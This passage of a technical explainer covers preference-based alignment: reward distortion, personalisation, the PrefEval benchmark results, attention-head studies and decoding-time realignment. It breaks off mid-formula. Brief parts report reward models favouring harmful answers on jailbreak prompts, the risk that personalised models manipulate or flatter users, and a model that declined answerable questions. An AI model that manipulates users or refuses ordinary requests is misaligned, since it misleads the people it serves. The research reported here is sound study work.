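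A KL constraint can make distortion grow exponentially in s. In Gölz and colleagues' example, raters mostly compare responses with a popular one that the reference model almost never produces. The reward model fits those frequent comparisons well but gets the order of the remaining responses wrong. The KL constraint effectively prevents the trained model from producing the popular response, so the model favors a bad one among the rest. This example requires a large mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those that the reference model produces. It is unclear how bad the distortion can get when the two match.

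Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, looks for a distribution of responses that no other permitted distribution beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. It achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee but does not fix every case. In the 70/30 example, X wins 52.6% of comparisons with Y, so without a KL constraint Nash learning also gives X to everyone.

### What more data can fix

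More comparisons from the same anonymous pool reduce random error, but in the 70/30 example they make the wrong answer more certain. With 100 comparisons, Y would come out ahead by chance about 30% of the time. With 1,000, that falls to about 5%, and with 10,000 it almost never happens. More data can also cover more topics and weaken some of the starting model's leanings, as with the inherited values.

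Single anonymous choices cannot reveal how strongly people feel. If everybody in a second population values X over Y by 0.104, X also wins 52.6% of comparisons there, so the choices from the two populations look exactly alike. Yet average utility favours Y in the first and X in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such data, even with unlimited comparisons.

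Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose also recording how long each choice takes. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person chooses once the evidence builds up to a threshold. People who feel strongly reach the threshold sooner, so in the 70/30 example, quick choices of Y would indicate strong preferences that the win rate doesn't measure. The researchers prove that times and choices together are enough to recover the average preference, even if each anonymous person makes only one choice.

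The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold. The method avoided the persistent error of choice-only methods on simulated data and on an existing experiment in which people chose between rewards at different times. Echenique and colleagues could not test it on standard preference datasets because these do not yet record response times. Reading two long chatbot answers also takes time, which would have to be separated from the time spent deciding.

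Knowing which comparisons came from the same person also helps. Shirali and colleagues show that even pairs of comparisons by the same rater allow an approximate correction to DPO. If every type of user has judged every item, a corrected version of DPO can find the model that maximises average reward. But this version learns only from items on which all the types agree, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss function that trains the model directly on comparisons, as DPO does, can correctly use the other items. Their alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, which takes more computation and storage.

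Some methods preserve disagreement between raters instead of averaging it away. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that output a range of scores for each response. They tested these on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of judgements scored the harmful response higher for 25% of the jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into misbehaving. An ordinary model trained only on the harmlessness judgements did so for 4%. One of the new models did so for 13% when each response was scored by the low end of its range, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. It could detect that raters disagreed about a response without being told what they had disagreed about.

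*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes training several reward models so that the share of models preferring each response matches the share of raters who prefer it. A developer could train a language model on each reward model and let users pick the one that suits them. But many combinations of reward models reproduce the same shares, so Halpern and colleagues do not expect to recover individual raters' preferences. A student who dislikes games and wants detailed proofs might find no model that fits both preferences.

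None of these methods can determine from anonymous data whether the student belongs to the 70% or the 30%. Even a perfect estimate of average utility has limited value in the example, because giving everybody Y instead of X raises average utility by only 0.2, while giving each group its favourite raises it by 0.9.

### Why different users get similar answers

A single reward pushes the answers all users get in the same direction, so they would become similar even if raters had no shared biases. Shared biases add to the effect. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) argues that raters tend to prefer text that seems typical or familiar, and that training on their preferences therefore reduces variety.

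The KL-penalised solution shows how. Suppose that the reward is a response's real quality q plus a bonus for familiarity, α × log π_ref(y | x). Substituting this into the solution gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q/β).

An exponent above 1 shifts probability toward responses that were already likely. If the reference model gives the gamified plan 80% and the collaborative plan 20%, and the two are equally good, then setting α equal to β squares both probabilities. After rescaling, the gamified plan rises to 94%. Halving β raises it to 98.5%.

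Instruction-tuned models often repeat themselves. On the 22 tasks with many correct answers, Sorensen and colleagues drew 100 responses from each model and counted the distinct valid ones. Given only a task description, the instruction-tuned Gemma model averaged about six, compared with about 40 for the Spectrum-Tuned version. Pretrained models did poorly with a description alone because most of their answers were invalid. When also given three examples, they averaged 44 distinct valid answers, compared with 21 for the instruction-tuned models.

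The instruction-tuned models also matched the spread of human opinion less closely than the pretrained models did. This held on all seven datasets and in nearly every comparison, largely because the instruction-tuned models concentrated their probability on one answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models from different developers also give similar answers to open-ended questions, so a user who tires of one model's suggestions may get much the same ones from another.

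If a model rarely produces a study plan without games, the student has little to choose from, however many times they ask. Variety alone would not solve this, since a model could offer many different plans and still put games in most of them.

### Should models learn personal preferences instead?

In the June 2026 position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea argues that pooled training serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, training favours directness, and the model suits the 40% less well. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and tone at once is served even worse. Gârbacea adds that raters come disproportionately from English-speaking, Western and educated populations, so pooled feedback barely reflects some users' preferences.

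The central claim is that personalisation can help people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. This holds in the 70/30 example if the system can tell the groups apart, but it is less certain in practice because a system can misjudge what someone wants. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over unpersonalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised text tasks.

One objection is that current models already satisfy most users. Gârbacea replies that people cannot compare them with a personalised model they have never tried, and that high average satisfaction can hide a badly served minority. A more serious objection is that a model with a detailed profile of a user could manipulate them or tell them only what they want to hear. Gârbacea accepts this risk and proposes that style, tone and level of detail should adapt to the user, while factual accuracy and safety should stay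 the same for everyone. The student's request clearly fits within these limits. Political questions are harder because an emphasis that suits the user can also shape what they believe, so Gârbacea asks for extra safeguards there.

A model trained on pooled data can still adapt to a user if its prompt describes them, which is a good reply to the demand for personalised learning. Gârbacea lists this among the available methods and notes that it requires no change to the model's parameters, though long histories may need lossy summaries and prompts may affect surface behaviour more than reasoning. The theorems about pooled feedback don't rule this out, because they concern information that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Once that information is in the prompt, the reward model can give the same response different scores for different users.

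How well this works depends on whether the training data contained such descriptions. If every comparison in the 70/30 example were labelled with the rater's group, the reward model could learn a lead of 1 for X in one group and a lead of 3 for Y in the other. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They show that, with enough data, a single model trained and given each user's group memberships meets the best possible distortion guarantee for every group at once, even when groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite response that the KL constraint allows, that group's distortion approaches 1, which means almost no loss.

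Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning that ignored groups. The method requires each person's group during both training and use. Developers also have to choose the groups beforehand, and few would think to include one such as students who dislike games.

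If the description of the user appears only when the model is in use, the model has to rely on what it learned elsewhere. Suppose a note about the user leads the reference model to give Y a probability of 80%, but the reward model ignores the note and still scores X higher by 0.104. Preference training then reduces Y to 59% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.02, it reduces Y to about 2%, so the note has almost no effect. This is an extreme case, because real reward models take the prompt as input and developers such as the Qwen Team ask raters to reward responses that follow instructions. The model should follow a preference stated as an instruction more reliably than one it has to infer from a description.

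## Why does a model disregard a preference it has been told?

A model can disregard a stated preference because it has lost track of the preference, because it fails to work out what the preference means for the question, or because the preference has too little influence on the answer. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a benchmark that helps to distinguish these causes. It tested models from 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so its scores are weak evidence about current products. But PrefEval also shows how the same model performs with and without a reminder to use what it has been told, which overall scores do not.

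### Questions that a generic answer gets wrong

Each PrefEval test pairs a preference with a later question whose usual answer would violate it. For example, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans, and a user with a phobia of birds asks for an interactive pet for an apartment. Zhao and colleagues generated about 10,000 such pairs with Claude 3 Sonnet, then filtered them by hand and with language models. They also asked five models the questions without giving them the preferences, and prioritized pairs where the answers most often violated the preference. The final set has 1,000 preferences on 20 topics.

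As on HorizonBench, this selection lowers scores, to close to zero for a model that ignores the preference. So a high score is good evidence that the preference affected the answer.

Every preference comes in three forms. In the explicit form, the user states it in one sentence. In the choice-based form, the user picks the only suitable option from a list, such as the one video game without pixel art. In the persona-driven form, the user mentions the preference in passing during a conversation of four to eight turns about something else. For example, a school librarian planning a reading event mentions needing gluten-free snacks.

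Zhao and colleagues then inserted unrelated turns from real chatbot conversations, up to about 100,000 tokens. They normally put the preference at the start and the question at the end, so lengthening the conversation also moved the two further apart.

The model writes a free answer, and Claude 3 Sonnet makes four yes-or-no checks: whether the answer violates the preference, whether it mentions a preference, whether it gets that preference wrong, and whether it is helpful. The checks combine into four types of error, and an answer passes only if it has none of them. For the question about New Orleans, the errors might look like this:

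| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Unaware violation | Recommends jazz clubs and mentions no preference |
| Hallucinated preference | Recommends jazz clubs "since you love live jazz" |
| Inconsistency | Notes that the user dislikes jazz, then recommends a jazz club |
| Unhelpful response | Says it has no record of the user's preferences and recommends nothing |

Human raters agreed with the judge's overall verdict on 92–97% of a sample of answers, depending on the form of the preference.

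### What one added sentence changes

Six models followed an explicit preference only 10–17% of the time on average when ten unrelated turns, or about 3,000 tokens, separated it from the question. Zhao and colleagues then added a sentence after the question, asking the model to consider the earlier discussion and give an answer "consistent with my preference". The table shows the results for the 56 questions about restaurant recommendations.

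| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

With the reminder, GPT-4o also rose from 7% to 98% at ten turns. The reminder doesn't include the preference or change the model's parameters, so Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o must have been able to find the preference and write a suitable answer, but they rarely did so without it.

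At 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, the reminder no longer helped Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that they had lost track of the preference. Without a reminder, o1-preview did only slightly better than Gemini. With one, it could still find and apply nearly every preference, so its failures had a different cause. Zhao and colleagues caution that o1-preview may not be a fair comparison, since it reasons at length before it answers. That reasoning may have let it search the conversation when it was reminded.

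The reminder does add one useful fact, that the user has a preference relevant to the question. This is always true in PrefEval, so a model loses nothing by assuming it, but in ordinary use the model has to judge relevance itself. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a model that was given a user's stored preferences and asked to suggest a gift for a cat. The model raised the probability of irrelevant words such as "reunion" and "lively", which pushed its answer towards a party. A model can evidently give a preference too much weight in one answer and too little in another.

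The experiment also cannot show whether the preference had any influence before the reminder. Suppose the student who dislikes games would get the collaborative study plan 20% of the time without mentioning that dislike. If the remark about games raises the log-odds of that plan by 0.5, its probability rises to 29%, and tripling the remark's effect would raise it to 53%. If the remark has no effect, tripling that effect leaves the probability at 20%. A reminder could help in both cases, because it might strengthen an existing influence or cause the model to look for the preference, but realignment can only amplify an influence that already exists.

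Newer models still benefit from reminders. Guo and colleagues tested both preferences that users had expressed and preferences that a model could infer from related ones. For instance, a person who wants cruelty-free beauty products may also want eco-friendly cleaning supplies. Five of the seven models scored higher on inferred preferences with a reminder than on expressed preferences without one. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also improved with a reminder, but still scored lower on the inferred preferences.

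### When the model loses track

The loss of a preference is more gradual when averaged over all 20 topics than in the restaurant results, where it looks sudden. Zhao and colleagues also tested retrieval, in which a search tool selects the five earlier exchanges most similar to the question and puts them in the prompt.

| Model | Unrelated turns | No help | Reminder | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
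| Claude 3 Sonnet | 10 | 13.4% | 99.0% | 92.2% |
| | 70 | 7.8% | 86.8% | 77.7% |
| | 300 | 8.1% | 54.9% | 69.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10 | 15.8% | 91.7% | 84.7% |
| | 70 | 8.8% | 48.3% | 63.0% |
| | 300 | 7.5% | 31.8% | 51.4% |

At ten turns, both models did better with the reminder than with retrieval, so finding the preference was not the main difficulty. At 300 turns, retrieval did better than the reminder by 15 points for Sonnet and 20 points for Haiku. The retrieval prompt also reminded the model to follow any relevant preferences, so its advantage probably came from showing the model the right exchange. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in the GPT-5 models at a much greater length. Retrieval worked only about as well as a reminder at 142,000 tokens, but it worked best at 247,000.

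The results for the three forms of preference support this reading. With a reminder and ten unrelated turns, Haiku followed 91.7% of explicit preferences but only 61.0% of persona-driven ones, so inferring the preference was a large part of the difficulty. At 300 turns, it hardly mattered how plainly the user had stated the preference. Haiku's figures fell to 31.8% and 28.9%, and Sonnet scored about 55% on all three forms.

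Position matters as well as distance. When Zhao and colleagues moved a preference to different points in a 100-turn conversation, both Claude 3 models followed it less often when it was near the middle than near the beginning or end.

Models followed a preference more often when the conversation also contained preferences on other topics. For three of the four models tested, adding an earlier preference that contradicted the original one helped even more than adding an unrelated one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated mentions of a topic draw the model's attention to it. If so, models disregard a preference partly because it isn't prominent enough in the conversation, and a change in weight might correct that.

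### Mentioning a preference and violating it

Without reminders or other prompting methods, most errors in PrefEval were unaware violations, in which the model broke the preference without showing any awareness of it. Adding these methods greatly reduced such errors, but some of the new answers were inconsistent, stating the preference correctly and then recommending something that violated it. In these cases the model had found the preference but failed to apply it.

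A model may acknowledge a preference and then contradict it because it gives the preference too little weight. It may also lack relevant knowledge. For example, it might note that the user avoids silicones and then recommend a make-up primer because it has not learned that the primer contains them. Giving the preference more weight would not correct that error. PrefEval may also undercount these inconsistent answers, because the instructions for its judge describe a violation as a recommendation that contradicts the preference without acknowledging it. A judge that applied this wording strictly would miss many of them.

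Prompting also led models to invent preferences or refuse to answer. Claude 3 Sonnet often replied that it lacked information about the user's preferences instead of answering. Both errors became more common as conversations grew longer, as one would expect if the prompt required the model to use a preference it could no longer find.

*Know It, Act on It* (2026) more directly separates remembering a preference from acting on it. It tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences, once by asking about the preference and once by setting a task that called for it. The systems often did well on the questions but poorly on the tasks. The study sorted the failures into retrieval, comprehension and application. The most common were comprehension failures, in which a system had the right memory but misinterpreted what it meant for the task.

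Giving the preference more weight would not correct this. The exact shares are less certain, because AI judges did the scoring and each preference appeared in a single passage with few distractions. Retrieval would be harder with real users' histories, so retrieval failures would probably make up a larger share.

### Training a model on its own reminded answers

If a model can follow preferences when reminded, training might teach it to do so without the reminder. Zhao and colleagues tried this with the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, a small open model. They collected the answers it gave when reminded of the preference, using questions from 16 of the 20 topics and no unrelated turns in the conversation. They then fine-tuned the model on these answers, inserting zero, five or ten unrelated turns between the preference and the question.

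On the four topics left out of training, the fine-tuned Mistral-7B followed preferences without a reminder more often than the original model did even with retrieval. It was trained on conversations with ten unrelated turns, but it also improved in conversations with 70. The original model had written the training answers, so it could already respect a preference. Fine-tuning mainly made it do so without a reminder, and when the preference was further back in the conversation.

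Training only on explicit preferences also improved performance on implicit ones. With five unrelated turns, accuracy on persona-driven preferences rose from 2% to 55% for restaurants and from 15% to 74% for hotels. Gains on choice-based preferences were smaller, from 4% to 14% for restaurants and from 11% to 52% for hotels. A user who rejects three restaurants doesn't say why, so the model still has to infer the reason.

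These results support the view that the model already had much of the needed ability before fine-tuning. They don't show that changing a single strength would work as well, because fine-tuning can simultaneously change how a model searches a conversation, interprets it and writes an answer.

To see what fine-tuning had changed, Zhao and colleagues measured the share of the model's attention that went to the preference text in 100 unseen examples. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes as the model processes a new one. The preference text's share rose consistently, by up to 4.97%.

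More attention to the preference might have caused the improvement or been a by-product of it. Zhao and colleagues did not change the attention directly to test which. Their comparison of explicit and choice-based preferences is a reason to be cautious about the first explanation. Models followed the choice-based preferences less often, but the attention patterns showed no clear difference. A model can therefore attend to the relevant text without using it well.

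### Switching off parts of the model

A more direct test is to interfere with a component and see whether the output changes. Most language models process text in a series of layers, each containing many attention heads. A head collects information from earlier tokens and adds its result to a running set of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers use and add to. At the end, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The logits determine the probabilities.

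Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry a user's style and interests. They gave instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models a profile of a user's past writing and a task, such as writing a headline. They then switched off one head at a time and measured how well the model predicted the text that the user had really written. A head's score is

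average loss without the head − average loss with it,

with the loss averaged over the user's tokens. The researchers selected the heads with the highest scores. These were few in number, and different users' sets barely overlapped.

To strengthen the effect of these heads, the method runs the model twice for each token, once intact and once with the selected heads switched off. It then computes

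new logits = intact logits + γ × (intact logits − logits without the heads).

If a word's logit is 2.0 with the heads and 1.5 without them, setting γ to 1 raises it to 2.5. This method resembles realignment, except that realignment compares the model with and without the preference text.

The results were mixed. On movie tagging with Qwen2-7B, the method reached 39% accuracy, compared with 24% for the best of three other methods that also contrast two sets of logits. On scholarly titles, it did worse than all three with every model. Human raters judged its headlines the better match for the user's profile in 40 of 100 cases, against 34 for one of the other methods, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The main comparisons do not include the unmodified model, so they do not show how much amplifying the heads improved the results.

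The selection method could also pick heads that help to predict any text. Switching off such a head would raise the loss on the user's text too, and the score does not subtract this general effect. The small overlap between users' lists is evidence against this, because generally useful heads should appear on every list, but noisy measurements could also make the lists differ. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues report that randomly chosen heads worked less well, which is better evidence that the choice of heads matters. None of their tasks involved a preference stated outright, such as a dislike of games.

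### Components that pull in opposite directions

In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested an idea closer to the realignment view. They proposed that a model may already contain computation that supports the desired answer, but that other computation outweighs it. They use "preferences" to mean desired behaviours, such as writing a good summary or a positive film review, not the wishes of individual users.

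In the most relevant of their tasks, the model is given a passage that contradicts what it learned in training, and the answer in the passage counts as correct. One passage says that Kering owns Arsenal football club. Like the student's remark, the passage has to compete with a strong default.

For 300 questions, the researchers zeroed the output of each of Llama-3-8B's 32 attention layers, one at a time, and measured how this changed the logit advantage of the passage's answer over the remembered one. In 283 cases, at least one layer raised the advantage by more than 0.5 and another lowered it by more than 0.5. The model answered the Arsenal question with "Kering" even though one layer lowered that answer's advantage by 6.8.

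Preference training shifted this balance, but some layers still opposed others. In a version of the model trained with DPO to follow the passage, the average effect of eight of the 32 layers had switched between helping and hindering, and eleven layers still lowered the advantage of the passage's answer. Opposing effects were also common in summarisation but rare in the film reviews, where they appeared in only 28 of 300 cases even at a low threshold.

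Switching off a single head sometimes changed the model's answer. One passage named Tim Story as the director of the 2001 film *Planet of the Apes*. The intact model correctly answered "Tim Burton" despite the passage, but with one head in layer 17 switched off, it answered "Tim Story". The researchers picked ten clear changes of this kind from 866 questions, so the examples show that one head can decide an answer, but not how often it does.

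Zhang, Guo and colleagues then trained small adjustments to the outputs of eight heads and left the rest of the model unchanged. They used 240 training pairs and only 1,024 adjustable numbers. The share of answers containing the passage's answer rose from 59% to 82–83%, compared with 89% for the DPO version. When the adjustment acted only while the model read the prompt, 65% of responses contained only the correct answer, but none did when it also acted while the model wrote. The adjustment had therefore changed the form of the answers as well as which source they followed.

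### Finding where a preference is used

If changing a component changes a model's behaviour, that does not prove the model normally uses the component for that behaviour. Cutting a radio's power cable silences it, but the cable does not control which station plays. Replacing an attention head's output with zeros can also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and later layers may react to that state.

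The experiments on where to place the adjustments support this caution. Zhang, Guo and colleagues compared heads chosen by testing the effect of switching them off, heads chosen by a probe, and three random selections. A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a head's output reveals which answer the text contains. It can find information that the model never uses.

| How the heads were chosen | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
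|---|---|---|
| Effect of switching them off | 78.6% | 83.5% |
| Probe | 85.6% | 75.2% |
| Random, three selections | 62.5–66.1% | 61.4–74.9% |

The figures are the share of answers that contained the passage's answer. Choosing heads by their measured effect didn't win in both models, as it should have if the best places to steer a model were always the ones that normally determine its answer. In Llama the probe did better, and in Qwen one random selection came within a point of the probe. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers trained the adjustments in two groups for the first method and in one group for the others. Still, it shows that an adjustment can work well at a location whose normal role is unclear.

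The evidence that components oppose one another is stronger than the evidence about what any particular head does. This evidence of opposition makes the realignment account plausible, since a model could represent the student's dislike of games and still produce a gamified plan because other components push the output towards one. But neither study tested users' stated preferences, so neither shows that models disregard them for this reason.

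A better test would be to run the model on the same question with and without the student's remark, then copy one component's output from the first run into the second. If the component carries the preference, the copied output should make a gamified plan less likely without changing answers to unrelated questions. Repeating the test with a reminder would show whether the reminder strengthens an existing influence or creates a new one.

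## How does realignment differ from fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning a model for a preference gives it something new to learn from, such as a set of examples or a different reward. Realignment changes the strength of a signal the model has already learned. In the KL-penalised objective, fine-tuning replaces the reward r with another function, while realignment multiplies r by λ. Multiplying by a positive number never changes which of two responses has the higher reward, so if the raters liked games, no positive λ can help the student, though training on the student's own choices could.

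Either operation can take place during training or generation. A developer can realign a model by retraining it with a smaller β, and can bring in a new reward at generation time by having another model score candidate answers. Some cases fall between the two. PrefEval fine-tuned Mistral-7B on answers the model had given when reminded of the user's preferences. This was ordinary training, but it was meant mainly to strengthen an ability the model already had.

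### Mixing two models

Retraining a model for every value of β takes a lot of computation. Decoding-time realignment (DeRa), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets the same range of strengths from two existing models, the reference model and one aligned model. It starts from the solution to the KL-penalised objective, with β/λ in place of β:

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [exp(r(x, y)/β)]^λ.

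As in DPO, the two models' probabilities can stand in for the reward, since exp(r/β) = Z(x) × π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). Substituting this and dropping Z(x)^λ, which is the same for every response, leaves

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1−λ) × π*(y | x)^λ.

So if training reaches the exact solution, models trained with different values of β are all mixtures of the same two models, the reference model and the aligned model. When λ is between 0 and 1, the mixture lies between them. When λ is above 1, the exponent on the reference model is negative, and the mixture goes past the aligned model in the direction of preference training.

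Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible responses, so DeRa applies the formula to one token at a time. Each model produces its logits for the next token, and the method computes

mixed logits = λ × aligned logits + (1 − λ) × reference logits,

then converts the result into probabilities as usual. Suppose that the next word in an answer to the student is either "game" or "friend". The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the aligned model gives 0.4 and 0.6. With λ = 2, the weight on "game" is 0.4²/0.6 = 0.27 and the weight on "friend" is 0.6²/0.4 = 0.90. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.23 and 0.77. At λ = 5, "friend" would reach 97%.

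DeRa needs no further training, but it does need the logits of both models, so it suits open models better than commercial ones. Running both models for every token also doubles decoding time and memory. Liu and colleagues tried averaging the models' parameters so that only one model had to run, but the results were worse. REAR and the related method Amulet use similar arithmetic to compare one model's outputs with and without the user's preference in the prompt.

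### Where token-by-token mixing is approximate

The exact mixture weighs complete responses, while DeRa weighs each token without accounting for the tokens that follow. Suppose an answer has two words and starts with "Solo" or "Group", and both models give each a probability of 50%. After "Solo", both models give the same probabilities for the second word. After "Group", the reference model gives "study" and "games" 50% each, but the aligned model gives "study" 90%.

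With λ = 2, the exact mixture gives "Group study" a probability of 61%, while DeRa, which mixes the models token by token, gives it only 49%. The two models assign the same probabilities to the first word, so DeRa leaves it at 50/50. The exact mixture raises "Group" to 62% because that word leads to a response that the aligned model strongly favours.

The discrepancy comes from rescaling the probabilities at every step so that they add up to one. In the example, the weights add up to 1 after "Solo" and 1.64 after "Group", and DeRa removes this difference by dividing by these totals. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, for the simpler case of raising one model's probabilities to a power, that the token-level and whole-response versions agree only if the totals from each step multiply to the same number for every response. The same argument applies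 to mixtures of two models. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) adds that the whole-response version favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations, as "Group" does here.

Sampling from the exact distribution is possible in principle but takes a lot of compute. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that existing approximate samplers for the one-model case don't reproduce that distribution accurately with a realistic amount of compute.

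The approximation may matter little in practice. Liu and colleagues trained a small summarisation model with a reward for summaries of a set length, then compared DeRa with models retrained from scratch at the corresponding values of β. The two earned similar rewards and produced summaries of similar lengths. On a harder task, summarising Reddit posts, they tried values of λ from 0.5 to 10 and had PaLM 2 judge the results on 1,000 posts. DeRa and the retrained models generally had similar win rates, even above λ = 1. Models with similar win rates can still give different answers, but a developer choosing a strength would want to know the win rates.

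Very high values of λ cause a different problem. When Liu and colleagues asked a model to rewrite lists of arguments as prose, it added claims of its own at λ = 0.011 and kept to the arguments at λ = 2. At λ = 5 it copied them word for word and inserted stray characters. The differences between two models' logits probably include noise as well as the effect of the reward, and a large λ multiplies both.

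*DeRaDiff* (2026) extends the method to image-generating diffusion models and also found values between 0 and 1 the most stable. Above 1, the mixture in a diffusion model may not be a valid probability distribution. A language model can go above 1 without this problem because mixed logits always give valid probabilities.

### Distilling the mixture into one model

Zhu and colleagues' method computes the probabilities of DeRa's mixture at each token and trains the reference model to match them by minimising the KL divergence. The training text contains no new preference judgements, so this is realignment even though it changes the model's parameters. The finished model needs only the usual amount of compute to answer, but its λ is fixed.

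They tested the method on reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer. The reference model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The aligned model was DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which other researchers had trained from the reference model with reinforcement learning on 40,000 maths problems. That training took 3,800 hours of graphics-processor time. DeepScaleR solves more problems than the reference model and writes less. Distillation took 200 steps of 16 examples each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two years of the AIME, a US mathematics competition, and on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

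| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH-500 | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30.00 | 19.58 | 80.23 | – |
| Distilled, λ = 0.5 | 38.33 | 28.75 | 83.70 | 17.42% |
| Aligned (DeepScaleR) | 37.50 | 30.41 | 85.20 | 33.86% |
| Distilled, λ = 1.5 | 41.25 | 30.83 | 85.20 | 37.48% |
| Distilled, λ = 2 | 37.50 | 28.33 | 84.98 | 42.11% |
| Distilled, λ = 10 | 29.58 | 25.00 | 81.58 | 50.83% |
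| λ = 2, repeated once | 29.17 | 25.00 | 81.35 | 54.63% |
| λ = 2, repeated twice | 14.58 | 15.42 | 75.93 | 60.48% |

Zhu and colleagues repeated the process by mixing the original reference with the newly distilled model and distilling again. They write in their abstract that the 54.63% reduction came without any loss of performance. That is fair compared with the reference, since AIME24 fell from 30.00 to 29.17, a difference of two answers out of 240, and the other two scores rose. But the model lost all of the aligned model's gain on AIME24, where DeepScaleR scored 37.50. One more round of the process halved the AIME24 score.

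A moderate increase in strength thus improved slightly on the aligned model, while a large one made solutions shorter but less accurate. The repeated rounds also departed from the theory. If each distillation were exact, two rounds at λ = 2 would be equivalent to one at λ = 4, but they shortened the solutions more than a single round at λ = 10 did.

### Keeping the strength adjustable

For users who want to change λ themselves, Zhu and colleagues add a copy of the model's bottom layer before the original layers. They set some of the copy's weights to zero so that at first it passes its input through unchanged, then train only the copy. To answer a question, the model processes the text twice, once with the added layer and once without it, and uses λ to mix the two sets of logits.

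The added layer has to learn its signal, so this method begins with fine-tuning and makes that signal's strength adjustable afterwards. On Qwen2.5-7B, this fine-tuning trained 222 million parameters instead of 7.3 billion and took 50 minutes instead of 3 hours 35 minutes. The two passes double the memory the model needs to store earlier tokens, and answers take longer.

The researchers trained the layer on short maths solutions to turn a slow reasoning model into a fast one. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.67 on AIME24 at λ = 0, 42.92 at λ = 0.5 and 11.25 at λ = 0.75. Its average solution shrank from 10,576 tokens to 8,718 and then to 712. Although λ can be varied continuously, a small change in it can alter the model's behaviour abruptly. Setting λ to −0.25, which pushes the model away from short solutions, raised the score to 55.00.

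They also applied realignment to dialogue. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on conversations to make the reference models, then trained these with DPO on a general preference dataset. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed competitor, and AlpacaEval 2 has a version that corrects for judges' bias toward long answers. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge.

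| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: DPO | DeRa, λ = 2 | Arena-Hard: DPO | DeRa, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.2 | 36.5 | 45.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.2 | 28.6 | 26.2 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.4 | 4.5 | 15.6 | 9.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.4 | 4.5 | 11.6 | 19.8 |

Doubling the strength clearly helped the two larger models. The result for Llama-3.2-3B is doubtful because its AlpacaEval score fell while its Arena-Hard score rose. Its two AlpacaEval figures, with and without the length correction, are also identical to those of Qwen2.5-1.5B, so one pair may be a copying error.

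The gain for Qwen2.5-7B is also larger than the theory predicts. Setting λ to 2 should be equivalent to halving β, but when Zhu and colleagues retrained the model with half the β, it scored 26.9 on AlpacaEval 2, far below DeRa's 36.5. DeRa was therefore a poor estimate of what retraining would produce in this case. This is probably because one pass through the data left DPO well short of the ideal solution, so a smaller β made little difference, while DeRa went further in the direction of training.

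All these scores measure agreement with a general judge. A student whose tastes differ from the judge's could find the stronger model worse.

### What a mixture cannot produce

A response with zero probability in the reference model also has zero probability in the ideal aligned model, so no mixture of the two can produce it. Real language models give almost every text at least a tiny probability, so in practice this limit is rarely absolute.

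Suppose the reference model gives a suitable study plan a probability of one in a million, and the aligned model makes it ten times as likely. With λ = 2, the plan becomes about a hundred times as likely as under the reference model, or one in ten thousand. Raising its probability to about 50% would require λ = 6, even if no other response became more likely, and every other difference between the models would also be six times as strong. If preference training left the plan's relative probability unchanged, there is no difference for λ to amplify.

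Training on the model's own samples has the same difficulty. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) considers methods that sample responses from the reference model once and then only reweight them. If the samples contain none of a useful set of responses A, the method loses at least

β × log(1/(1 − P(A))),

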